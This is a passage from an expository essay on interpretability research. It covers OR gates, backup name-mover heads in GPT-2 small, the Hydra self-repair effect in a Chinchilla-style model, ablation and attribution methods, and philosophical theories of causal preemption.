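
Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two causes of such misses. The first is flatness, as in this example. It is common in attention, where a weight close to its maximum hardly responds to small changes, so they recompute the attention weights exactly and use slopes only for what follows. The second is cancellation. If a component's direct effect and its effect through later components nearly cancel, a small error can make the estimate almost vanish. They therefore repeat the estimate with the slopes through one layer at a time set to zero, and average the magnitudes of the results. Three of the worst misses that this corrected had direct effects of about 5, 12 and 0 times their total effects.

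These corrections bring the estimate closer to the effect of ablating one component, but in an OR gate that effect is itself small. The correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which also uses the curvature of the output, has the same limitation. It flagged between 7% and 19% of components in three models for correction and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%. For unit B, adding curvature raises the estimate for a₁ only to about 0.00025. Starting from the corrupted run helps much more, because the slope there is 0.14, which understates the true rise of 0.964 but is large enough to notice.

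### Sorting the edges of GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the difference between noising and denoising into a way of finding OR gates. They divide the edges that lead to a receiving component into three kinds:

- AND: the receiver affects the output only if all these edges are intact.
- OR: the receiver has its full effect as long as at least one of them is intact.
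- ADDER: each edge adds its own share to the receiver's effect.

Noising finds AND and ADDER edges, and denoising finds OR and ADDER edges, so the researchers ran each search in both directions. They classed edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. They first checked this reasoning on a one-layer transformer with two heads, which they wired by hand as each type of gate. When they noised the OR gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning found one head and the gradient method found neither. When they denoised it, all three methods found both heads.

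The sorting of edges into AND, OR and ADDER classes was tested in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Each of 30 trials per receiver removed one or two random incoming edges of the same class. The change in the model's predictions was measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more. Removing one OR edge had little effect.

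Chen and colleagues then compared whole circuits on the name task and two others. In one, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the other, it has to follow "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself". For each task they built circuits of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, both by noising alone and by a combined search that scores each edge in both directions. Deleting a combined circuit from the model did more damage than deleting a noising circuit of the same size, especially with the gradient method. OR gates would lead us to expect this, because deleting a noising circuit leaves the other half of the gate in the model, where it can still carry on the task. But the two kinds of circuit did about equally well when run on their own, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are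 better.

On the name task, they also matched the edges ACDC found with the roles earlier researchers had assigned to the heads by hand. The OR edges into a given receiver came almost entirely from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads (which detect that a pattern has occurred before) feed the same S-inhibition head (which steers later heads away from the repeated name). The AND edges into a receiver mostly came from heads with different roles, such as the two kinds of head that an induction head relies on. At the final output, the three name movers from the opening example form an ADDER gate, so the small loss from removing all three must come from something other than an OR gate at the output.

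### What the sorting depends on

An edge's class depends partly on how many edges each search returns. If noising returns 100 edges and denoising only 60, some ADDER edges will be missing from the denoising list and will count as AND edges. If denoising returns 140, some ADDER edges will count as OR edges. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140, found the least confusion when the sizes were about equal, and used roughly equal sizes afterward. But if the two circuits are exactly the same size, removing the ADDER edges they share will leave as many OR edges as AND edges in any network.

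The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates that Chen and colleagues report for GPT-2 small come from the combined search and depend on the method. ACDC gives nearly equal numbers of the three types, while the gradient method and Edge Pruning give far fewer OR edges because they select edges by their individual effects. The ranking of the types by importance varies less between methods. Replacing ADDER gates changed the output most, and AND and OR gates contributed less, in about equal amounts.

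Another problem is that the searches measure effects on the model's output, whereas the definitions concern effects on the receiver. Suppose that either of two heads, H₁ and H₂, can produce the answer alone, and that H₁ depends entirely on one earlier head, A. Corrupting the edge from A to H₁ leaves the output unchanged, because H₂ still produces the answer. Restoring that edge in the corrupted run activates H₁ and brings back the answer. The searches therefore classify the edge as an OR edge, although H₁ has no other source. For simplicity, Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that receivers act directly on the output, but many heads in GPT-2 small act mainly through later heads.

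The removal test only partly deals with this. Removing one edge would also have a small effect if the edge did nothing or if the receiver were itself redundant. A jump in the effect when the second edge is also removed would be stronger evidence of an OR gate. The study plots both removals, but for OR gates it discusses only the first in the text. A real OR gate may not show the jump, because one with three or more inputs still works after losing two. The test also combines results from many sentences, so it does not show what happens in any single one.

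Despite these problems, the study partly meets Mueller's challenge. It found edges in a trained language model that matter little when removed alone but do matter when restored alone, and many of them come from heads with the same role. The structure also looks like symmetric overdetermination rather than preemption. An OR edge has to carry a signal in the clean run that is enough to restore the answer without the others. Heimersheim and Nanda suggested thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but a backup head that is inactive in the clean run carries no such signal, so denoising its edge would not restore the answer.

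The evidence still lacks a particular case, with a named receiver on a named sentence and its activation when both inputs are intact, when each is corrupted alone, and when both are corrupted. Researchers could run this test on one of the S-inhibition heads with little computation. Mueller also seems to have been right that additive effects are the norm, since the ADDER gates contribute most. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same sorting to two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but used it to follow circuits during fine-tuning and did not test it again. It also simplified ADDER gates to OR or AND gates, depending on what the circuit was for.

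### Why repeated searches return different circuits

If a greedy search keeps one edge of each OR gate more or less arbitrarily, repeated searches should return different circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the name task, ACDC's noising circuits disagreed on about 127 more edges than its combined circuits did. The difference was about 510 edges for Edge Pruning and 15 for the gradient method, which misses OR edges consistently. This fits their explanation, but the combined search uses two measurements of each edge instead of one, and the Edge Pruning version averages them, which would make repeated results more alike even without OR gates.

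Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this kind of variation in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of copying the token that had followed a five-token pattern earlier in the prompt. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, three for each combination of model and vocabulary, with vocabularies ranging from rare to common words. The circuits differed in their edges, as if the models handled rare and common words separately. But edges found with one vocabulary also improved performance on the others, and in the four larger models a core of edges shared by most of the vocabularies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers attribute the differences to greedy pruning, in which small differences in the input can change which of several redundant edges are kept. As a check, they trained small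 transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the name task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, about twice as many as random sets of those sizes would. Both pick the right name every time. They also found a circuit of three edges, and searches that excluded any one of those edges still produced good circuits. They consider this different from having backups, because the alternatives exist in normal operation, not only after an ablation.

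Their results do not show two routes joined by an OR gate, however. When either circuit was deleted and the rest of the network left running, the model picked the right name 46% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If either route were enough in the full network, the model should still have succeeded with the other deleted. Perhaps both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share, or edges outside the circuits interfere when they are active. The search also favours this outcome, because its training objective partly rewards circuits whose deletion makes the rest of the network perform badly. Each circuit is therefore sufficient on its own yet necessary in the full network, whereas neither of two symmetric overdeterminers is necessary.

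*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence against large backup circuits. Researchers found circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, deleted each one, and repeated the same gradient-based search on what was left. The new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour. The paper notes that a backup could still be spread over many more edges, or need a different objective or dataset to find. The test could also miss an OR gate inside the original circuit, since deleting the circuit would cut the connection between the component receiving the gate's inputs and the output, so its other inputs could no longer affect the output through it.

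## Name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small

The three name movers' contributions add up at the final output, so an OR gate there cannot explain why removing all three has so little effect. The effect is small mostly because other heads change what they write once the name movers are gone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found these heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* while working out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because the missing word names the recipient.

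Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits.

### How the circuit picks a name

Someone could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice, and giving the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads and works in much the same way:

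- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last word of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name movers at the last word attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary".

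To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They kept all other heads at their original outputs and recorded the change in margin. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) caused the largest drops. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised the margin. They called these two heads negative name movers, because they attend to a name and then lower its score.

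### Eight heads that take over

Most roles in the circuit had several heads, so the researchers removed all three name movers together to see whether they had missed any. The margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search with those heads removed and found others that directly influenced the output. They kept the eight with an effect of more than 2%, a cut-off they acknowledged was arbitrary, and called them backup name movers.

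Of the eight backup heads, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. Head 11.2 mostly copies "John", the wrong name, so it is hard to see as a stand-in for the name movers. The negative name movers wrote against the answer less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to write in its favour. Wang and colleagues did not know how the compensation worked, and guessed that it came from training with dropout.

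### What each group contributes

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal, this time replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, on four samples of 96 sentences from a single template. The margin fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, which is the result in the opening example. They also calculated how much each head's output adds directly to the margin, before and after the removal. The fourth row below is the margin minus the heads' contributions.

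| Source | Intact network | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| MLP layers and the rest | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct effect is 2.52 and their total effect is 0.28, so self-repair offsets 2.24, or about 89% of the loss. The backups supply half of that. The rest comes from heads outside the documented list, whose combined effect on the answer changes from negative to positive. The negative name movers probably account for some of this change, which would mean that they suppress the answer less, not that they take over the name movers' role. Some of the change in every row may also come from the final rescaling, since the scale differs between runs.

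The backups are also active in the intact network, where they contribute 0.57. Removing all eight while the name movers still work causes a drop of 0.30, slightly more than removing the three name movers does. Someone who only ablated each group separately would conclude that they matter about equally, although the name movers contribute more than four times as much.

Removing all eleven heads lowers the average margin by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects (0.67). Removing the backups lowers it by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when they are not. With all eleven heads removed, the average margin is still about 1.27, and the model gets 71% of the sentences right.

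### Which backups could have responded

A backup can be preempted only if something stops it, and in a transformer a head can be stopped only by components in earlier layers. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so a head in layer 9 cannot respond to 9.6 or 9.9. It cannot respond to 10.0 either, because layer 10 runs later.

| Backups | Name movers they can respond to | Reading |
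|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 9.7 | none | contributors that work alongside the name movers |
| 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.6 and 9.9 | possibly preempted by those two |
| 11.2, 11.9 | all three | possibly preempted by any of them |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 write exactly the same vectors whether or not the name movers are removed. If removing these two heads does more damage once the name movers are gone, later components or the final rescaling must treat those vectors differently. Nothing was suppressing the two heads, so they were not preempted, and "backup" is a misleading name for them.

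The other six are late enough in the network to respond, and the change has been measured in at least one of them. Head 10.6 attends strongly to "Mary" even in the intact network, where it adds only 0.07 to the margin. With the name movers removed, it adds 0.21. This looks like early preemption, except that it is a matter of degree, as if Billy always threw a pebble and would have thrown a rock if Suzy had not thrown first. The head's 0.07 is an ordinary contribution, and only the additional 0.14 was preempted.

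### Lewis's chain through the residual stream

David Lewis handles early preemption with causal chains, which connect the cause to the effect through an event between them, such as the flight of Suzy's stone. By then Billy has already decided not to throw, so the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's stone.

In his 1986 *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis imagines two systems that can each produce the same effect. One is reliable and already running, and the other is unreliable. He throws a switch that turns off the reliable system and starts the unreliable one, which happens to work. His act caused the effect even though it made the effect less likely. To show this, he picks an intermediate event, and it is essential that this event happened "well after the reliable system was already turned off".

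In GPT-2 small the last backups are in layer 11, so the intermediate event has to come after the heads of that layer have produced their outputs. Let n be the sum of the vectors that the three name movers wrote. A candidate for the intermediate event is the presence of n in the residual stream after layer 11. The chain then has two links:

- The presence of n depends on the name movers. Without them the other heads would have added something with a similar effect, but it would not have been n.
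- The margin depends on the presence of n. If a researcher subtracts n after layer 11, the backups have already written their intact outputs and can't respond. The margin falls by the direct effect of 2.52, to about 0.05.

Lewis considered an objection to chains of this kind: if n had been missing, that would have been because the name movers never wrote it, and then the backups would have taken over. He answered that this reasons backwards from effect to cause. If n had been missing, the name movers would still have acted and suppressed the backups, but would somehow have failed to write n. That claim needs some argument in the case of stones and bottles, but in a network anyone with the weights can subtract n at the end.

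A more serious difficulty is that the presence of n may not be an event at all. Suzy's stone is a separate object from any stone Billy might have thrown, whereas the stream holds only a total, and the same total could have come from other vectors. We could instead choose a coarser intermediate event, that the stream after layer 11 favours "Mary". The margin depends on that event, but the chain breaks because the event does not depend on the name movers, since the stream would have favoured "Mary" without them.

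So a chain exists if one head's share of a sum can count as an event. That seems reasonable here, since the weights determine exactly what each head added and a researcher can remove that share alone. But by the same reasoning, a chain runs to the margin from every head that writes anything relevant to the two names, including the backups, so all of these heads count as causes.

### Freezing the backups

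The 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition lets us change the candidate cause while holding other variables at their actual values, and it needs no intermediate event. Gong and colleagues did this experimentally by removing the three name movers and freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network, so that the backups could not respond. The definition permits this because those outputs are the backups' actual values. The margin fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to 1.72.

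To judge whether the name movers caused an effect, we need one that either happens or does not. We can define the effect as the margin exceeding some level.

| Effect: the margin exceeds a level between | Does removing the name movers prevent it? | Does it with the eight backups frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.29 and 2.57 | yes | yes |
| 1.72 and 2.29 | no | yes |
| 0 and 1.72 | no | no |

The accounts disagree in the middle row. Under the simple test of dependence there is no cause, because the margin would have exceeded the level anyway, but under the Halpern-Pearl definition there is one. That definition also requires a cause to be minimal, so if removing one or two of the name movers is enough, the smaller set is the cause, and if all three must be removed, each is only part of a cause.

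The name movers can still count as causes in the bottom row, because the definition lets us freeze any heads. With the eight heads that most closely track the name movers' activity frozen, the margin falls by 1.97, to about 0.32. Only three of those eight are documented backups, so other heads evidently do much of the repair. Freezing every later component would leave the margin at about 0.05.

The most natural description of the effect is that the model scores "Mary" above "John", which puts the level at zero. An average of 0.05 is too close to zero for one answer to hold across all sentences. The name movers are a cause on any sentence where their direct contribution exceeds the margin, which probably happens on many sentences but not on many others.

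Heads 9.0 and 9.7 produce the same outputs with or without the name movers, so freezing them has no effect. The entire 0.57 loss comes from the six backups in layers 10 and 11. Freezing eight randomly chosen heads also caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across the four samples. Freezing the documented backups has a larger effect than freezing a typical random set, but some random sets would have as large an effect.

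### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking at direct effects on the two names. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that does not require knowing the right answer. Their method, conditional co-ablation, compares the effect of removing a head before and after a given set of heads has been removed.

Let S be that set, here the three name movers, and u a candidate head. Write z₀ for the list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, that the intact network produces, and z with a subscript for the logits after removing whatever the subscript names. The effect of removing u is then a list of changes, measured in two situations:

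- with S present: d(u) = z₀ − z_u
- with S removed: d(u | S) = z_S − z_{S and u}

To turn a list of changes v into one number, they take its variance, weighting each token i by the probability pᵢ that the intact network gives it:

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

They average this over the prompts. Subtracting the mean v̄ removes any shift common to all tokens, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The weighting means that changes to tokens the model considers unlikely hardly count. The score of u is the growth in this number:

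score(u) = E(d(u | S)) − E(d(u))

A head that matters equally in both situations scores about zero, however important it is.

The researchers ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and measured how well each ranking picked out the eight documented backups. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not one, so guessing would give 0.5. Their score reached 0.941. The best standard attribution method they ran on the intact network, a form of corrected attribution patching, reached 0.665, and ranking heads by d(u) alone reached 0.603. Using only the damaged network gave 0.758, so comparing it with the intact network matters. Because only eight of the 141 heads are backups, an AUC of 0.941 still leaves room for error, and only four of the top eight heads were backups.

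To test whether any damage of the same size would have exposed the same heads, Gong and colleagues scored 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in lost margin, size of the change to the logits, and depth. Removing these matched sets gave an average AUC of 0.40 on new prompts, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to something specific to the name movers.

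The labels are not fully independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing what changed. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. It has five heads that attend to the right name and are built to copy it, but contribute little in the intact network. Three of them are documented backups. On this list, Gong and colleagues' score reached 0.983 and single ablation reached 0.444.

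The score can also fill gaps in a proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if, whichever of its parts are removed, it still behaves like the full network with the same parts removed. Their own circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit's margin and the network's up to 3.09 apart. Gong and colleagues removed only the name movers and compared how much margin the circuit and the network lost. With no backups in the circuit, the losses differed by 0.47. Adding the documented backups reduced the difference to 0.30, and adding the eight top-scoring heads reduced it to 0.24.

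### Why a backup can look like an irrelevant head

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be found by examining heads one at a time in the intact network. Their proof constructs a network with a primary path, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 when the primary path is present and 0 when it is removed, and let b and n both have activation 1. The logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

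where w is the list of changes that favours the answer. The activation of n does not appear in the formula. The number in square brackets, which says how much of w reaches the output, is as follows:

| | Nothing else removed | b removed | n removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary path present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary path removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, removing either b or n has no effect. The slope of the output with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is zero when q is 1, and the slope with respect to n is always zero. The two components also have the same activation. Any method that uses only a component's activation, its slope and the effect of removing it must therefore give b and n the same value. In the bottom row, removing b takes away the whole of w, so b gets a positive score and n gets zero.

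The proof covers only methods that look at each component by itself. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows the name movers' activity finds the backups with an AUC of 0.93, without removing any components. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the correct name from the end of the sentence gives an AUC of 0.96, but requires knowing what the circuit does.

The formula also shows that a high score does not establish preemption. Multiplied out, the bracket is q + b − qb, which is symmetric in q and b. For values of 0 and 1 this is an OR gate, and b is the backup only because of the order in which we remove things. If the network contains a separate unit that computes (1 − q)b, the primary path silences that unit and this is early preemption. Otherwise it is symmetric overdetermination. The score is the same in both cases. In the formula, b is 1 whether or not the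 primary path is there, so freezing b at its intact value would not reduce performance. In GPT-2 small, freezing the backups does reduce performance, which is better evidence of preemption than the score.

A second proof expresses the change in a head's effect as a sum of interactions. Count a single head's own effect as an interaction of one. The interaction between two heads is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. For three or more heads, it is the joint effect minus the interactions within all smaller subsets. The effect of removing any set is therefore the sum of the interactions within all its subsets. Since d(u | S) is the effect of removing S and u together minus the effect of removing S, every interaction that does not involve u cancels. This leaves u's own effect, d(u), plus all its interactions with members of S, so the change from d(u) to d(u |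 S) is the sum of those interactions.

With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. The method measures only their sum, so it would miss interactions that cancel one another. It needs 283 runs of the network for the 141 candidates.

### Other models and other mechanisms

Backups have been documented only in GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues tested eight other models, from Pythia with 160 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on a different task: predicting the next token when a random sequence repeats. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads together with either the ten heads that scored highest or ten random heads. Removing the highest-scoring heads did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the random ones, across all eight models.

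This is weak evidence that the models have backups. Ablating a head that is important in its own right also does more damage than ablating a random one, whether or not the head compensates for anything. The simpler method of choosing heads by their separate ablation effects did better in three of the eight models, and corrected attribution patching did slightly better on average (6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70).

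Gong and colleagues tested more directly, on GPT-2 small, whether the score predicts which heads carry out the repair. They removed a set of heads, froze one other head at its intact output, and counted any further loss as that head's repair. They repeated this for four sets of heads and three kinds of prompt, and compared the ranking by repair with the ranking by score on separate prompts. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive in 11 of the 12 comparisons but averaged only 0.123. It was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads.

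Removing the name movers cannot change the output of any other head in layers 0 to 9, because the earliest name mover is in layer 9. Freezing one of those other heads therefore has no effect, so 118 of the 141 candidates have a repair of exactly zero, though their scores can still differ. Only the 23 candidates in layers 10 and 11 can repair anything. Freezing them one at a time would take about two dozen runs, but would miss any two heads that can each make up for the other.

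## Compensation between layers in Chinchilla, and the question of late preemption

The backups in GPT-2 small are single heads that respond on one kind of sentence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, which has 32 layers and 7 billion parameters and follows the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla. It was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of creating the backups in GPT-2 small. The 1,209 prompts tested factual recall. Each gives a subject and a relation and leaves the model to supply the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball".

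### Removing one attention layer

For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues took the token that the intact model ranked first and recorded its logit minus the mean logit over the vocabulary. They then ablated all the heads of one attention layer at the prompt's last position, replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts. They averaged over the replacements because single ones gave widely different results. They also calculated how much each layer adds directly to that token's logit, keeping the final rescaling at its original value.

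For most prompts and layers in Chinchilla, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This was unexpected, because an ablation removes what the layer adds directly and may also break later layers that rely on it, so the total effect should be at least as large. The two measures hardly correlated except in the late layers.

This happened because later layers changed their outputs. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added much more to the leading token's logit than before, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

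To measure the compensation, the researchers summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers for each ablated layer and prompt, then fitted a line relating this sum to the ablated layer's direct effect. The slope was about 0.7 in the middle layers, so later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. It was below 1 for every layer after the 13th. The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how consistently the compensation followed the size of the loss across prompts, not how much of the loss the network recovered.

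When an early attention layer was ablated, other attention layers supplied a considerable part of the compensation. By the time layer 22 was ablated, the MLP layers mattered more, and for layer 23 they supplied almost all of it. So where compensation is most regular, it happens because the MLP layers push the leading token down less, not because another attention layer takes over the missing layer's work.

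### What later studies confirmed and revised

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads instead of layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so that ablating a head that had supported the correct token raised the token's score. Some of the repair came from the final rescaling, which McGrath and colleagues held fixed, so their 70% figure excludes it.

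Other work also finds that late layers suppress some tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that neurons which suppress particular tokens are most common in the final layers of every model examined. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of models counting the letters in a word, the final MLP layer removed about 7.5% of the probability of the correct answer. Late suppression can therefore worsen a model's predictions as well as temper its confidence.

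Layers also oppose one another without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, where 0 means the outputs are at right angles and −1 means they point in opposite directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Some of what looks like a response to damage may therefore occur because the next layer has less to correct. This doesn't account for layers 18 and 20 in Chinchilla, because the reversal appears mainly in the very next layer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent compensation is generally the release of opposition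 already at work in the intact model, though they do not rule out components that switch on only after an ablation.

Neighbouring layers do not always back one another up, either. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together raised the model's prediction error by 15–33% of the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. For three layers spaced apart, the figure was 96–103%. If the layers backed one another up, the figure would be above 100%, as it was when Gong and colleagues removed eleven heads from GPT-2 small.

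### Why a forward pass of fixed depth leaves no room for late preemption

McGrath and colleagues asked which component is responsible for the model's answer, the layer that acts in the intact network or the ones that would compensate for it. That depends partly on the kind of preemption involved. In the standard example of late preemption, Billy's stone is already on its way and nothing stops it until Suzy's has broken the bottle. A transformer like Chinchilla runs all 32 layers on every input and produces its output only after the last of them, so the output cannot prevent any layer from acting. If attention layer 20 adds less when layer 18 is intact, the cause must be something that layer 20 reads in the residual stream before there is any output. That makes it early preemption, as with the backup name movers in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small.

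Even so, Collins describes a case by Ned Hall and L. A. Paul that fits layer 20 better than one in which Billy stands by and does nothing. Billy and Suzy push a heavy box together. Billy could move it alone and Suzy could not, but when Billy sees her using all her strength, he pushes too lightly to move it by himself, and they move it together. Both pushes seem to be causes, although without Suzy's, Billy would have pushed harder and the box would still have moved. A layer that contributes something in the intact network and more when another is missing has the same structure, except that in Chinchilla the extra contribution makes up for only about 70% of what is lost.

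Late preemption can reappear if we choose an effect inside the network. Suppose the stream comes to favour "baseball" after layer 18, and layer 20 does not make its backup contribution because the stream it reads already favours "baseball". If the effect is "the stream comes to favour 'baseball'", then the effect itself stops the backup. Without layer 18, the same effect would have occurred two layers later, much as Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. We don't know whether Chinchilla works this way, because McGrath and colleagues left open what the compensating heads respond to.

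### Networks whose output can stop a backup

An early-exit network checks its answer partway through and skips the remaining layers if its confidence is high enough. Suppose one has 32 layers and checks after layer 20. A component in layer 18 raises its confidence in "baseball" enough for it to stop there, so it never runs layer 25, which would also have produced "baseball". If a researcher ablates the component in layer 18, the check fails, the remaining layers run, and the network still answers "baseball".

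Lewis's chains of dependence fail here, as they do for the bottle. The event between the component and the answer is the network passing the check. If the network had not passed, layer 25 would have run and the answer would still have been "baseball", so the answer does not depend on any event in between. But in a network of fixed depth, we can choose an intermediate event after the last backup has run.

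Late preemption may be possible in text generation, because a model writes one token at a time and reads what it has already written. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers. At each step, the models raised the scores of all the answers and lowered the scores of those they had already given. Suppose a model lists three French cities and begins with "Paris". Writing "Paris" makes the model unlikely to write it again. If an ablation at the first step alone had made the model begin with "Lyon", nothing would yet have lowered the score of "Paris", and it would probably have come second. If we take the effect to be the appearance of "Paris" in the list, that appearance cuts off the later route to it.

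That would be late preemption, but researchers have documented only the suppression of earlier answers. Nobody seems to have shown that an ablation at the first step only delays the answer. The early-exit network above is invented, and none of the self-repair studies described so far reports a case of either kind.

### Very finely described events

Philosophers' three proposals for late preemption can still be tried on Chinchilla, because they are meant to cover preemption in general. The simplest is the strict view of events, on which any difference in how or when an event happens makes it a different event. Lewis rejected this view partly because people readily say that a postponed seminar is the same seminar.

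In a forward pass of fixed depth, an ablation does not change when the output arrives, so only its content can differ. The finest description of the content is the exact vector of logits, and the coarsest in common use is which token ranks first. To see how much depends on this choice, take an invented network in which "baseball" leads "football" by 3.0 logits. Suppose that later layers restore 70% of any change, and consider four components, none of which responds to the others:

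| Direct effect on the lead | Lead after ablation | Lead after ablation with later layers frozen | Exact logits change? | Lead falls below 2.5? | First-ranked token changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 2.9 | yes | no | no |
| −1.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | yes | no | no |

On the simple test of dependence, all four components are causes of the exact logits, two are causes of a lead of at least 2.5, and none is a cause of "baseball" ranking first. In general, if later layers restore a share r of the loss, removing a component with direct effect D overturns a lead of M only when

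(1 − r) × D > M

With r = 0.7, D must be more than 3.3 times the lead, or more than 10 logits here. With the later layers frozen, D only has to be more than 3 logits, so the component with a direct effect of 4.0 is large enough.

If the effect is the exact logits, nearly every component of a real network is a cause. The exceptions are components whose replacement happens to equal their original output, or whose effect disappears in rounding. Even the component in the last row, which works against "baseball", counts as a cause, much like the pudding eaten before the fatal poison.

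Models often choose the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the effect of an ablation can also be described as a change in probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis defined dependence in such cases as follows: an event depends on another if its chance would have been much lower without it. If only "baseball" and "football" are possible, a lead of 3.0 gives "baseball" a probability of 95%. Ablating the component with a direct effect of 4.0 lowers this to 86%, or to 27% with the later layers frozen. The fall to 27% is clearly large, but the definition leaves it unclear whether the fall to 86% is large enough to count.

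Describing the effect in finer detail also doesn't make it depend on its cause when the backup is perfect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a small model whose output is y = x + f, where x is one component's output and f is the output of a later component that reads x. On a given input, x normally equals some number u. The later component gives f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. In the intact network y = u + 0, and when x is set to 0, y = 0 + u. The outputs are identical, so even a complete description of the output doesn't make it depend on whether x is u or 0. Stephen Yablo and Michael Strevens have argued against Lewis using similar cases, where the backup would have produced the same effect in the same way at the same time.

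Attention layer 18 in Chinchilla counts as a cause only because later layers do not fully compensate for its ablation. If they did, layer 18 would no longer count, although it would have written exactly the same vector. This is a weakness in an account of what layer 18 did.

### Quasi-dependence

Lewis avoids this by defining quasi-dependence in terms of copies of the process in other surroundings, such as a copy of Suzy's throw with Billy absent. Collins adds that the copy must obey the same laws of nature.

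It is not obvious what corresponds to a law in a network. If the weights are laws, the copy must occur in the same network, on another prompt where layer 18 writes the same vector and later layers would contribute nothing extra, and such a prompt may not exist. If the weights are part of the surroundings, a researcher can alter layer 20.

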